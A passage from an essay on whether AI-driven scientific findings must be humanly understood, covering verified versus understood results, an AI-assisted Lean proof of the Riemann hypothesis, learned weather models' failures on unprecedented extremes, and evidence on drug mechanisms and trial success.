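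They also divide understanding into three abilities. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim, its assumptions and its limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge the claim and reject it if necessary. Capability retention is the community's ability to keep doing the work without depending wholly on a particular AI system. Heidari and Mohseni think AI threatens the last two most. A pharmacologist might follow an AI's account of the migraine pill yet be unable to spot a mistake in it or work out how the next pill works.

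This leads them to distinguish verified findings from understood ones. Researchers can verify a finding by, for example, repeating an experiment or checking a proof by computer. An understood finding is a verified one that people can also explain, defend and contest, so a persuasive but untested theory is neither verified nor understood. In 1985, cardiologists had verified that encainide suppressed extra heartbeats but not that it saved lives, although many could explain at length why it should.

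### Three grounds

Heidari and Mohseni's first reason for this aim is that understanding is worth having for its own sake. Many people agree, and without their support astronomy would get much less public money. But someone can value understanding for its own sake and still think that ten years of it are worth less than one life.

Their second reason is practical. People who understand a system can anticipate its failures, find out what went wrong and fix it. This is in tension with the assumption that AI does all of that better. Heidari and Mohseni answer that an accurate system may not stay accurate in a new domain, and that somebody has to confirm its accuracy and its aims without relying entirely on the system. That seems right, but the check doesn't always require understanding, as randomised trials show. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this reason would be weaker if people could independently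 verify that AI systems were reliable and shared human aims.

The third ground is collective self-determination. A society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and people can't properly contest what they don't understand. This argument is more convincing when an AI recommends something for everybody at once, such as a plan for rationing vaccines, because the people who lose out can't decline it and need to be able to argue with the reasons. It is too strong for a single pill, since patients can contest the migraine pill without understanding how it works, by criticizing its trial, refusing to take it or suing the maker.

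Heidari and Mohseni argue that relying on AI may differ from the way scientists already rely on things they can't explain. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few biologists could do by hand what their statistical software does, but somebody else can. When people stopped doing a task themselves, the understanding usually passed to specialists or toolmakers whom others could question, but with AI it may pass to nobody. AI can also take over the checking and criticism through which people would otherwise notice that something was wrong.

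### Whether understanding costs lives

Heidari and Mohseni respond to the optimists' strongest objection, which is that if AI could cure a disease years sooner, insisting that people understand the research would cause avoidable deaths. The first of their four replies is the most important. Their framework applies to what scientists record as understood, and doctors can use a treatment that has passed its trials while scientists keep looking for the explanation, as happened with anaesthetics and is still happening with lithium. Heidari and Mohseni therefore agree with the optimists about the migraine pill.

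They also reply that people who use what nobody understands lose some ability to foresee and correct the consequences, and that in the extreme, humanity's survival may depend on being able to rebuild or replace the systems it relies on. They add that in a great emergency speed may come first, even in how the research is done. For such emergencies they propose an "urgent-need track", in which researchers could hand both the experiments and their interpretation to AI. The stakes would have to be exceptional, and the people affected or their representatives would have to decide on it democratically. The researchers would have to disclose that they had used the track and give the results priority for explanation later. Because democratic decisions are slow, a legislature would probably need to agree the terms before an emergency.

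They admit that explaining treatments that already work takes money away from finding new ones. Suppose a funder pays for 100 projects a year, each with a 5% chance of producing a new treatment. If 20 of those projects explained existing treatments instead, there would be one fewer new treatment a year on average. That could still be worthwhile if the explanations make later projects more likely to succeed, or prevent another disaster like the one with fialuridine. Explaining that disaster gave researchers a way to test similar drugs. If the new explanations do neither, the funder is supporting understanding for its own sake, and patients get fewer new treatments.

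For findings that people use before they understand them, Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules:

- **Labelling:** a paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any human can explain why it holds.
- **Dependence:** an argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
- **Building understanding:** funders pay for the work of explaining such findings, and institutions give researchers credit for it.
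- **Priority:** researchers start with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others rest on, and findings that bear on what research should pursue or what it means for people.

The first two rules would take almost no effort to follow, and they would extend something like Zittrain's public record of intellectual debt to all of science. The priority rule is the most useful, because it would put a daily pill that millions of people take for decades near the top of the list and an unexplained wart cream near the bottom. But a yes-or-no label for whether anyone can explain a result is crude, because researchers can partly explain most real cases, as they can with metformin.

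Labels also depend on people being honest about what they understand. Heidari and Mohseni don't think anyone can police how researchers use AI in private, so they want examiners and reviewers to test whether authors can defend a claim without AI. They disclose that the wording of their own paper's central definition began with suggestions from Claude, and that Claude used Mohseni's outline to draft the part containing the four rules. By their standard, this is acceptable as long as they can answer for it.

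### False confidence, lost curiosity and stranded discoveries

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett worry that scientists who use AI may stop understanding what they study without realising it. Their paper "Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research" (2024) describes three mistakes. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do because an AI model predicts it well. They may think they are exploring every hypothesis worth testing when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also think a model is neutral, although it reflects the choices of the people who built it and the data they used.

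Psychologists have found a good deal of evidence for the first mistake. In experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding highly, then lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. This suggests that we can reasonably test whether people understand a result by asking them to explain it, but not by asking whether they feel they understand it.

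The second mistake matters more for drug discovery. Most AI drug design starts from a known protein. If every company worked this way, they could test thousands of candidates and believe they had searched widely, while barely touching the diseases with no known target. Labeling each finding wouldn't help, because the labels wouldn't cover the findings that nobody had made.

*After science*, a 2025 essay by Evans and Duede, argues that control over nature is starting to outpace understanding and sometimes arrives without it. In the past, curiosity led people to try to understand nature, and control often followed. If people can get what they want from nature without understanding it, they may become less curious about it and ask fewer new questions. Duede, a philosopher, also defended the use of opaque models for discovery in 2023. The two positions are consistent, because a scientist can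 be justified in using each hint from a model even if the field as a whole gets worse at asking questions.

Whether curiosity fades is an empirical question, and the history of medicine gives some reason to doubt that it does. Aspirin already worked well in 1971, and John Vane still wanted to know how. But aspirin was one of a fairly small number of famous puzzles, and ten thousand unexplained molecules might together get no more attention than aspirin did.

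In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter has a more practical fear, that people won't be able to use discoveries they can't understand. A finding has to pass through laboratories, clinics and regulators before it helps anyone, and AI systems may come to express their findings in concepts with no human equivalent. Carter accepts that doctors use metformin without fully understanding it, but notes that people knew a great deal about it from a long chain of human work, from herbal medicine to clinical trials. He wants new archives for AI findings and separate AI systems to explain them.

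Carter goes too far in claiming that discoveries people can't interpret can't be deployed. People can use the migraine pill without knowing why it works, as long as they know what the molecule is, how to make it, whom to give it to and whether it worked. His argument about the volume of discoveries is stronger. If AI systems produce millions of findings and no institution can sort them, a cure could go unread, and the shortage of clinical trials will leave many candidates untested even if everyone understands them.

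### The instrumentalist reply

Instrumentalists hold that theories are tools for predicting and controlling things, so a theory that works is a good one even if nobody understands it. They can cite Newton, who could calculate the pull of gravity but couldn't say what caused it, as Leibniz complained. Physicists have used quantum mechanics for a century while disagreeing about what it implies about the world, and engineers were right to build lasers and computer chips with it without waiting for them to agree.

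These precedents are weaker than they look, because people understood Newton's theory even though they didn't know what caused gravity. They could work out what the theory implied for each planet. By the nineteenth century, astronomers had found that Mercury's orbit was turning faster than the theory predicted, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. That discrepancy was a clue to Einstein's theory of gravity. With an opaque model, it might have looked like noise, or disappeared when somebody retrained the model on newer data. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, argues more generally that theories people can read help them find errors, form new hypotheses by analogy and connect different fields.

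Instrumentalists, though, have a better argument in medicine than in physics. Patients and taxpayers pay for medical research mainly because they want people to get well. Hardly anyone would choose a full account of Alzheimer's disease in 2040 over a cure in 2030. Heidari and Mohseni wouldn't either, since they would let doctors use the cure. The remaining dispute is over how much effort should go into explaining things that already work, and an instrumentalist will agree to some if explanations lead to better results later.

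So the instrumentalist needs to know what people lose in practice when they have good answers without explanations. There is no evidence from medicine yet, because no AI-discovered drug has passed its trials with its mechanism unknown. Mathematics and weather forecasting have both had successful opaque results, and any failures took quite different forms in the two fields.

### Mathematics: a proof without an explanation

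A computer-checked proof has no side effects, so if people lose something by not understanding it, the loss has nothing to do with safety.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It says where the zeta function can equal zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians estimate the number of primes up to *x* with the integral of 1/ln *t* from 2 to *x*. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error in this estimate never exceeds a fixed multiple of √*x* ln *x*. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

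Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports his explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day and certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, and that it proves that exact statement rather than a similar one with altered definitions. They had also run the proof through several independently written checkers, in case it exploited a bug in Lean's own. None of this required knowing why the hypothesis is true, so the proof is an unusually clear case of a finding that is verified but not understood.

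Mathematicians who tried to learn something from the proof got very little at first. Alpöge had posted a short note outlining the argument, but it made no sense to experts. One of them told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has done much to promote Lean, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

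They could at least see what kind of mathematics the proof used. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, wrote in a blog post on the day of the release that it appeared to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a web of links between number theory and other fields (Tao 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). He ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had digested them, and put this one last.

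Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo used three AI systems to help write *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page guide to the argument for the zeta function. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It doesn't prove this inequality but reduces it to thirteen further hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright, and it takes some of what it needs from the Lean code. A reader can therefore see the outline of the argument but still has to trust the computer for much of the difficult part.

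#### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein puts it at about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/230 of the original's length, and he and others confirmed that it is correct too. At 40 lines to a page it would fill about 1,900 pages, but mathematicians have read proofs that long before. Nearly all of the original's length was therefore unrelated to the difficulty of the theorems.

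However, shortening a proof isn't the same as explaining it. Sernau's team also made an edition for people to read, which is several times longer than the compact one. Rubinstein puts it at 300,000 lines, and Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, puts it at 478,000. Paul-Olivier Dehaye once worked on the zeta function and was shocked to find that the proof drew on many of the same ideas, but he still doesn't find it elegant. By November 27, volunteers had made more than 2,000 further changes to the readable edition, but these had cut the material the final theorem depends on by only 1.5%. Dehaye thinks the effort is stuck and that getting further will take a bigger step than tidying.

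An AI can produce a correct proof and still leave people to find the ideas in it. Mathematicians keep their arguments short by stating a useful intermediate result once and reusing it, and a good intermediate result often contains the idea behind a proof. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared formal proofs with versions that spell everything out without such shortcuts. Human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library, achieved 73% of the compression available to them, while AI-written proofs achieved 31%. People might also struggle to find the ideas because AI proofs tend to differ from human ones. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that AI proofs resemble one another nearly twice as closely as they resemble human proofs, judged by the earlier results they cite, and that AI and human proofs are more likely to diverge when a theorem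 is harder to prove.

#### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a version of this argument in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries match. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest one. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest map must contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that a map containing it could be shrunk to a smaller one that also needs five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

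People complained that the proof showed the theorem was true without showing why. Heidari and Mohseni think mathematicians came to accept it partly because humans had designed the strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program that checked the cases. The Riemann proof is more opaque. Alpöge guided Claude for months and clearly contributed a great deal, but he writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and other experts can't yet follow the strategy he describes.

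The later history of the four-colour theorem supports the instrumentalist. Other mathematicians cut the list to 633 arrangements in the 1990s, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier used a proof checker to confirm the whole argument, but nobody has found a proof that a person could check by hand. The theorem has still been useful. In 1993, Neil Robertson, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas used it to settle a new case of Hadwiger's conjecture, a much broader claim about colouring networks, without needing a satisfying explanation of why the theorem is true.

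The same goes for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had proved many results by assuming that it or its generalised form holds. In 1976, for instance, Gary Miller gave a fast primality test that is certain to be right if the generalised hypothesis holds. Alpöge's proof covers the version Miller's test needs, so the test became certain to be right on the day the proof was checked. The method has also proved usable. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended it to whole families of number fields, though its result still depends on three published theorems.

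#### What mathematicians lose

Critics say mathematicians have always wanted more than the answers to famous problems. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish logical proof, which a machine can check, from intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can share and use elsewhere. Mathematicians used to produce both together because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first having some of the ideas. De Toffoli and Duede argue that an AI that produces only a logical proof has given an answer but not yet a solution.

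They were writing about an earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that a flow obeying these equations can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. The proof came as a 166-page paper and a Lean version. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen later found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, so anyone who studies the paper to learn why the computer accepted the theorem is studying a different argument.

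A few days before that release, Terence Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution of this kind could spoil the problem as a source of further progress. Engineers and weather forecasters already knew how to simulate fluids and had little use for the answer. The problem was valuable largely because of the methods people might invent while working on it. Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) predicts "proof indigestion", in which AI produces proofs faster than people can check them, write them up readably, referee them or work them into a definitive form. McBurnett quotes his view that this last step, which gives a result "its right proof rather than its first proof", is the most valuable part of the process.

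An intelligible proof is no use if it is wrong, and Alpöge's proof is preferable to such a proof even though nobody understands it. On the day Alpöge released it, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements false as printed. They also showed that its argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis.

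AI proofs do not always stay opaque. AI proved a weaker statement related to the hypothesis earlier in the autumn, and human experts had worked out the argument by October, according to Quanta Magazine. One of them called the implications "staggering". The work on Alpöge's proof is only weeks old, and people are doing it eagerly, with a lot of help from AI. That is weak evidence against the fear that curiosity will fade, because this was the most famous problem in mathematics. OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, and most of them won't attract ninety volunteers.

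In mathematics, a lack of understanding doesn't make a proven result less reliable. But people may not yet have had ideas that understanding the proof could give them, and that loss is hard to measure because nobody knows what those ideas would have led to. With an unexplained drug, the loss falls on whoever would have benefited from the next discovery, rather than directly on the patient taking it.

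### Weather: accurate until something new happens

Weather forecasters can tell within days whether a forecast was right, but a method that works on ordinary days may still fail on an extraordinary one.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental organisation that supplies forecasts to national weather services, has long run one of the best physics-based models. The model divides the atmosphere into boxes about nine kilometres across and uses the laws of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the air in each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats this calculation until the end of the forecast period. The method needs a supercomputer and approximates things smaller than a box, such as individual clouds, but people understand it well.

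Developers train a learned model on decades of past weather instead of giving it the equations. The data usually come from ERA5, the centre's hour-by-hour reconstruction of the global atmosphere. The model takes in the weather now and six hours ago and predicts the weather six hours ahead. Its prediction then becomes input for the next step, and forty steps make a ten-day forecast. The developers don't program in the rule that air flows around a low-pressure area, and nobody can tell what rules the model has learned by reading its millions of numbers.

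Such models went from curiosities to routine use in about three years. Nvidia released FourCastNet in 2022, and Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed. Remi Lam and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2023 that GraphCast was more accurate than the European centre's leading single forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, which covered different quantities, heights and times ahead. GraphCast made a forecast in less than a minute on one machine. The centre tested these models alongside its own, built a learned model called the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, and began running it operationally in February 2025. In July 2025 it added a version that produces a set of possible forecasts to show the uncertainty. The centre reported that its learned models beat the physics-based ones on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast.

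This is a major success for validation without explanation. Forecasters adopted the models because they had better scores, just as optimists say doctors should adopt treatments that pass trials. But the learned models haven't replaced physics. The centre still runs its physics-based model alongside them, and uses it to turn satellite and ground observations into the estimate of the atmosphere from which the learned models start their forecasts. ERA5 also comes from a physics-based model. Much of the weather information that the learned models rely on therefore comes through equations that people understand.

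#### Storms stronger than the training data

The storms that matter most may be stronger than any in the records used to train an AI weather model. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues studied this problem in "Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?" (2025). A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it is missing from the training data. The researchers trained one copy of the AI weather model FourCastNet on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data with every tropical cyclone in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale, removed. They then used both copies to forecast real Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

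The copy trained without strong storms predicted that a storm was coming but badly underestimated its strength. Sun said that it kept predicting a Category 2. It hadn't learned from weak storms how strong ones develop. Yet the two copies were about equally accurate for global weather as a whole. A forecaster who looked only at the usual scores would have found nothing wrong with this copy, and would have given people in the path of a Category 5 hurricane a forecast for a much weaker storm.

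The model did better in a third test, in which the researchers removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean region. It still had some skill at forecasting them there, evidently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. In a follow-up, Sun and other colleagues studied the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024, which was about twice as heavy as anything in the training data for that region. GraphCast forecast it well eight days ahead. The researchers concluded that GraphCast had learned from similar downpours in other parts of the world, and they found no sign that it had extrapolated from weaker ones.

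Learned models forecast unprecedented weather much better when similar weather has occurred elsewhere than when it is new to the whole planet. The second kind is the greater danger, and a warming climate will bring more of it. In their 2025 paper "Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes", Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested several leading learned models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, on events that broke local records for heat, cold or wind. The European centre's physics-based model did better on all three. The learned models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too mild for cold records, and their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken.

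Part of the reason is how developers train these models. Many learned models are penalised by the square of their error, which favours forecasts near the average. Suppose a storm with winds of 200 kilometres an hour is equally likely to hit either of two towns and leave the other calm. The forecast with the lowest expected penalty is 100 kilometres an hour in both towns, which is certain to be wrong in each. Developers can reduce this averaging by training a model to produce a range of realistic forecasts, as the European centre does in its newer version, but that doesn't supply examples of storms that have never occurred.

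Sun's result also has limits. FourCastNet was an early model, and later ones have done well on real hurricanes. A DeepMind model trained partly on records of nearly 5,000 past cyclones predicted the tracks of Atlantic hurricanes in 2025 more accurately than the leading physics-based models. But its training data included many very strong storms, so its success doesn't show how well it would predict a storm stronger than any of them.

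Some evidence suggests that learned models pick up real physics. Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam gave Pangu-Weather situations that never occur in nature, such as a steady source of heat in the tropics, and it responded much as theory predicts the atmosphere would. But a model can apparently learn a physical pattern within the range it has seen without learning how the pattern continues beyond it. Physics-based models can also fail beyond the range of past weather, since their shortcuts for clouds and rain depend partly on it. Energy is conserved even in a record-breaking storm, though, so forecasters have a reason to trust the equations where they have no data.

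The lack of understanding therefore does little harm on most days, but on a few it could lead to a great many deaths. Forecasters can limit the harm because they have both kinds of model. When the two disagree about an approaching hurricane, forecasters know to look more closely, and within a week they can see which was right.

The migraine pill is more like a learned weather model than a computer-checked proof, because its good average results may not hold for a patient unlike anyone in the trial. But a doctor treating such a patient has no second model to check the trial's results against.

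## Does knowing the mechanism improve a treatment's chances?

Somebody had to decide that the migraine pill was worth testing before it went into trials. If drugs with a known mechanism succeed more often than drugs without one, an unexplained molecule is less likely to work from the start, and a good trial result for it is more likely to be a fluke. Researchers have studied this in two main ways. They have compared drugs whose targets are backed by strong evidence with drugs whose targets aren't, and they have traced successful drugs back to see whether the discoverers began with a theory.

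### Genetic support for a target

Some people have a gene variant that weakens one of their proteins. If they rarely get a certain disease, a drug that blocks the protein may prevent it in others. In 2006, for instance, researchers reported that people with a broken copy of the gene PCSK9 had low cholesterol and far less heart disease. Drugs that block the PCSK9 protein reached the market in 2015.

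Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, measured how often genetic evidence is associated with a drug's success. They matched 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease, from a commercial database of drug development since 2000, against 81,939 links between genes and traits. Some links came from rare inherited diseases and others from genome-wide association studies, which search the DNA of large numbers of people for variants that are more common in those with a disease. A pair had genetic support if the target's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one. The 7.3% of pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as the rest to get from Phase 1 to an approved drug.

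In *ct-validation*, Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the analysis with their own software and got almost the same result as the original for each phase. Pairs with genetic support were 8% more likely to pass Phase 1, 59% more likely to pass Phase 2 and 26% more likely to pass Phase 3. (These ratios multiply to less than the overall figure of 2.6 because that figure leaves out every pair still in trials.) Genetic support therefore helps most in Phase 2, whereas AI-designed drugs have so far done better than others only in Phase 1.

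The advantage rose to 3.7 times when the evidence came from diseases caused by a single gene, where there is little doubt about which gene is responsible. The advantage didn't depend on how strongly a variant affected the disease. A weak effect can still be a good clue. For example, common variants in the gene for the enzyme that statins block change cholesterol only slightly, but statins lower it a lot.

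Researchers found most of the genetic evidence after the drug programmes had begun, so these figures show that it could have predicted success, not how much companies gained by using it. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that evidence from single-gene diseases also predicted later approvals. According to *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, the benefit of choosing targets using other genetic evidence remains unclear.

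The size of the advantage also depends on which trial records are used. When Kostiuk and colleagues pooled several open registries, the advantage fell to 1.5 times, though a single well-curated open source gave 2.9. Part of the fall is due to the higher base rate of success in the pooled data, 36% rather than 14%, which leaves less room for improvement.

Genetic support also doesn't guarantee that a target is good. Of the 19 genes behind inherited forms of diabetes, four are targets of approved drugs for type 2 diabetes. Genome-wide studies point to 862 genes, but these include only three more targets of approved type 2 drugs.

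The claim that knowing the mechanism improves a treatment's chances is broader than these results support. Every pair in the data had a known target, so the comparison excluded drugs without one. A genetic link also shows that changing a protein changes the disease, but not how. Because chance decides which variants a child inherits from each parent, the evidence resembles a small natural trial more than a theory.

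Knowing a little more about the mechanism may not help. Most variants lie outside genes, so researchers must work out which nearby gene each one affects. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* (Ji, Kerrebijn and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of doing this, using the trial records of 992 target–disease pairs. Targets picked by the crudest method, choosing the nearest gene, had 3.8 times the odds of approval of other targets near such variants. A machine-learning score that combines several kinds of biological data did no better, at 3.4 times. The third method looks for evidence that the variant changes how active a gene is, which is a step towards a mechanism, but it didn't predict approval.

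Genetics also gives critics concerned about safety some of the evidence they lacked. In *Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs*, Minikel and Nelson (2025) report that a side effect was twice as likely when genetic evidence tied the drug's target to a similar trait. A company can therefore look up some of a drug's likely harms before anyone takes it, but only if it knows the target. It can do this even if it is wrong about the rest of the mechanism.

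### Koller's argument about AI

In the essay "Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands" (2026), insitro's founder Daphne Koller argues that AI has improved the wrong part of drug discovery. She divides the work into finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and matching the drug to patients. Most of the visible progress has been in making the drug. insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype* says the field is building "better keys" for the "wrong locks". Koller, as quoted by Shaywitz, rejects the assumption that we already understand human biology well enough for AI to find cures quickly in what we know. She expects that without a better understanding of biology, AI will mainly produce failures faster.

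Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, the essay's companion, reports that of 640 new drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008, 54% failed. Lack of benefit accounted for 57% of the failures and safety for 17%. AstraZeneca's success rate from choosing a candidate to completing Phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, after the company became stricter about checking targets, confirming that enough of the drug reached them, and choosing which patients to treat. There was no comparison group, and the company changed several things at once, so better targets may explain only part of the improvement.

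Koller thinks the missing biology will be hard to get because much of it is specific to humans. The two most widely used mouse models of Alzheimer's disease reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes in human patients. Laboratory data on human cells are also less complete than they look. Switching off each human gene in a few hundred cell types would take about ten million experiments, but researchers have tried only roughly ten thousand such changes, in fewer than a hundred cellular settings, nearly all of them lab-grown cell lines.

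Companies, meanwhile, concentrate on the biology they trust. About a quarter of the drug–target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets. The number of new targets entering development fell from around 100 a year before the pandemic to 30, although the number of programmes had nearly doubled since 2015. This suggests that companies agree with Koller that a well-supported target improves the odds, but patients gain little from a fiftieth drug for the same target.

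Koller's company makes money by looking for targets, so she has a reason to call them the bottleneck. But most of her figures come from other people's research, and they fit the genetic results. The weak point in her argument is that a drug can also fail because too little of it reaches the diseased tissue or because the trial is badly designed, and Deep Phenotype admits that nobody has measured how many failures come from a wrong target. Koller asks only for models good enough for particular diseases, writing that "we don't need a universal causal model in order to make medicines".

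### Drugs found without a target

Until the 1980s, most drug researchers gave compounds to animals or cells, or noticed an effect in patients, and kept whatever worked, without starting from a target. The modern version of this approach is called phenotypic screening, and Recursion's method is an example.

Swinney and Anthony (2011), in *How were new medicines discovered?*, examined the 259 drugs the FDA approved from 1999 to 2008. Seventy-five were first in class, meaning they worked in a new way, and 50 of those were small molecules. Phenotypic screening had produced 28 of the 50 and target-based methods only 17, even though the industry had been concentrating on targets. Swinney and Anthony listed nine of the 28, including the epilepsy drug levetiracetam, as having an unknown molecular mechanism.

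Three years later, *The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann, 2014) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It credited target-based methods with 78 of the 113 first-in-class drugs from 1999 to 2013. Its count ran five years longer, which gave newer methods more time to produce drugs, and 33 of the 78 were biological products. It also defined phenotypic screening more strictly, as testing large numbers of compounds for an effect without a target hypothesis. Another 33 drugs had begun without a target hypothesis, but only eight of them met this definition. Chemists had found the other 25 by starting from compounds whose effects they already knew.

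By either count, at least 29% of the most original drugs began without a theory of which protein to act on. But neither count gives a success rate, because nobody recorded how many projects of each kind failed. The 78 successes with a target and 33 without would favor target-based projects if companies ran equal numbers of each kind, but not if they ran ten target-based projects for every one without a target.

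A known mechanism seems to help most in developing later drugs in the same class as an existing one. Swinney and Anthony credited 83 of these later drugs to target-based methods and 30 to phenotypic screening. Once someone has shown that acting on a protein helps patients, other companies can aim at that protein directly.

Lenalidomide, a treatment for blood cancers, is a real example much like the imaginary migraine pill. Chemists developed it from thalidomide because of thalidomide's effects on the immune system, blood vessels and cancer. The FDA first approved it in 2005. *Phenotypic Drug Discovery* (Vincent, Nueda and colleagues, 2022) reports that scientists worked out its target and mechanism only several years after approval. Patients were already benefiting from it by then. The drug redirects the cell's waste-disposal system to destroy proteins the cancer depends on. Nobody had deliberately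 made a drug that worked this way, but companies are now designing others that do, and these may help other patients.

Drug developers have long argued over whether a company should have to identify a drug's target before testing it in people. Vincent and colleagues think identifying the target is only one way to get the information a company needs, such as which harms to look for. Knowing the target may not provide that information. Researchers know which viral protein the hepatitis C drug daclatasvir acts on, but this doesn't explain how the drug works when there is less than one molecule of it per thousand copies of the protein.

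### Mechanisms that turned out to be wrong

A widely accepted mechanism can also be false. In the 2010s, several laboratories reported that cancer cells need a protein called MELK, and companies began testing OTS167, a drug that blocks it, in patients. In *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*, Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2017) used gene editing to disable MELK in breast cancer cells. The cells grew normally, although the theory predicted that they would stop dividing. OTS167 still stopped their growth, although it should have had no effect on cells without MELK if it worked by blocking that protein.

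The same laboratory then tested ten cancer drugs in this way. *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs* (Lin, Giuliano and colleagues, 2019) reports that every one killed cells that lacked its supposed target. One of them, OTS964, was meant to block a protein called PBK but killed cells by blocking another, CDK11. Earlier researchers had mostly studied the targets using other drugs or a method that reduces gene activity, and both can affect more than the intended protein.

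Ten drugs are too few to show how common the mistake is, and MDedge notes that the experiments used long-established cancer cell lines, which may behave differently from tumours in patients. Still, the results are a reason not to trust a drug just because its label names a target. A wrong target can do more harm than an unknown one, because if doctors mistakenly believe a drug targets PBK and give it only to patients whose tumours make a lot of PBK, they may leave out the people it would help.

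Optimists can use these experiments to argue that accepted mechanisms are unreliable. Lin and colleagues conclude instead that companies should test mechanisms more strictly before starting trials. When a drug enters trials for a type of cancer, it fails to win approval for that cancer about 97% of the time, and some of those failures might have been avoidable. Both conclusions can be right, because a mechanism that has passed a strict test is much more reliable than one that is merely widely accepted.

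### Theories that harmed patients

Doctors have also acted on theories without waiting for trials. From the 1880s, the American surgeon William Halsted treated breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. He believed the cancer spread outwards step by step, and that removing more tissue would therefore cure more women. Surgeons performed this operation, the radical mastectomy, for most of a century. A large American trial began in 1971, and its 25-year results showed that women who had less extensive surgery lived just as long.

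In the 1980s and 1990s, tens of thousands of women with breast cancer received extremely high doses of chemotherapy. In the laboratory, higher doses killed more cancer cells. The main obstacle was that they also destroyed the bone marrow, so doctors removed some of the patient's marrow or blood-forming cells first and returned them afterwards. In a trial published in 2000 of women whose cancer had spread, 32% of those given the high-dose treatment were alive after three years, compared with 38% of those given ordinary chemotherapy. The difference could have been chance, but the trial showed no sign of the expected benefit, and the high-dose treatment was much harder to endure.

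The case for beta-carotene, the pigment in carrots, was even more convincing. It can neutralise molecules that damage DNA, and people who ate more of it had less lung cancer. American researchers gave more than 18,000 people at high risk of lung cancer, mostly smokers and former smokers, either beta-carotene with vitamin A or a placebo. They stopped the trial early, in 1996, because those taking the supplements had 28% more lung cancer and 17% more deaths.

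These cases are strong evidence against replacing trials with theory, but much weaker evidence against using theory to choose which treatments to test, which is all most critics of black boxes want. Testing beta-carotene was reasonable, and the test protected people who might have taken it later.

### The Russo–Williamson thesis

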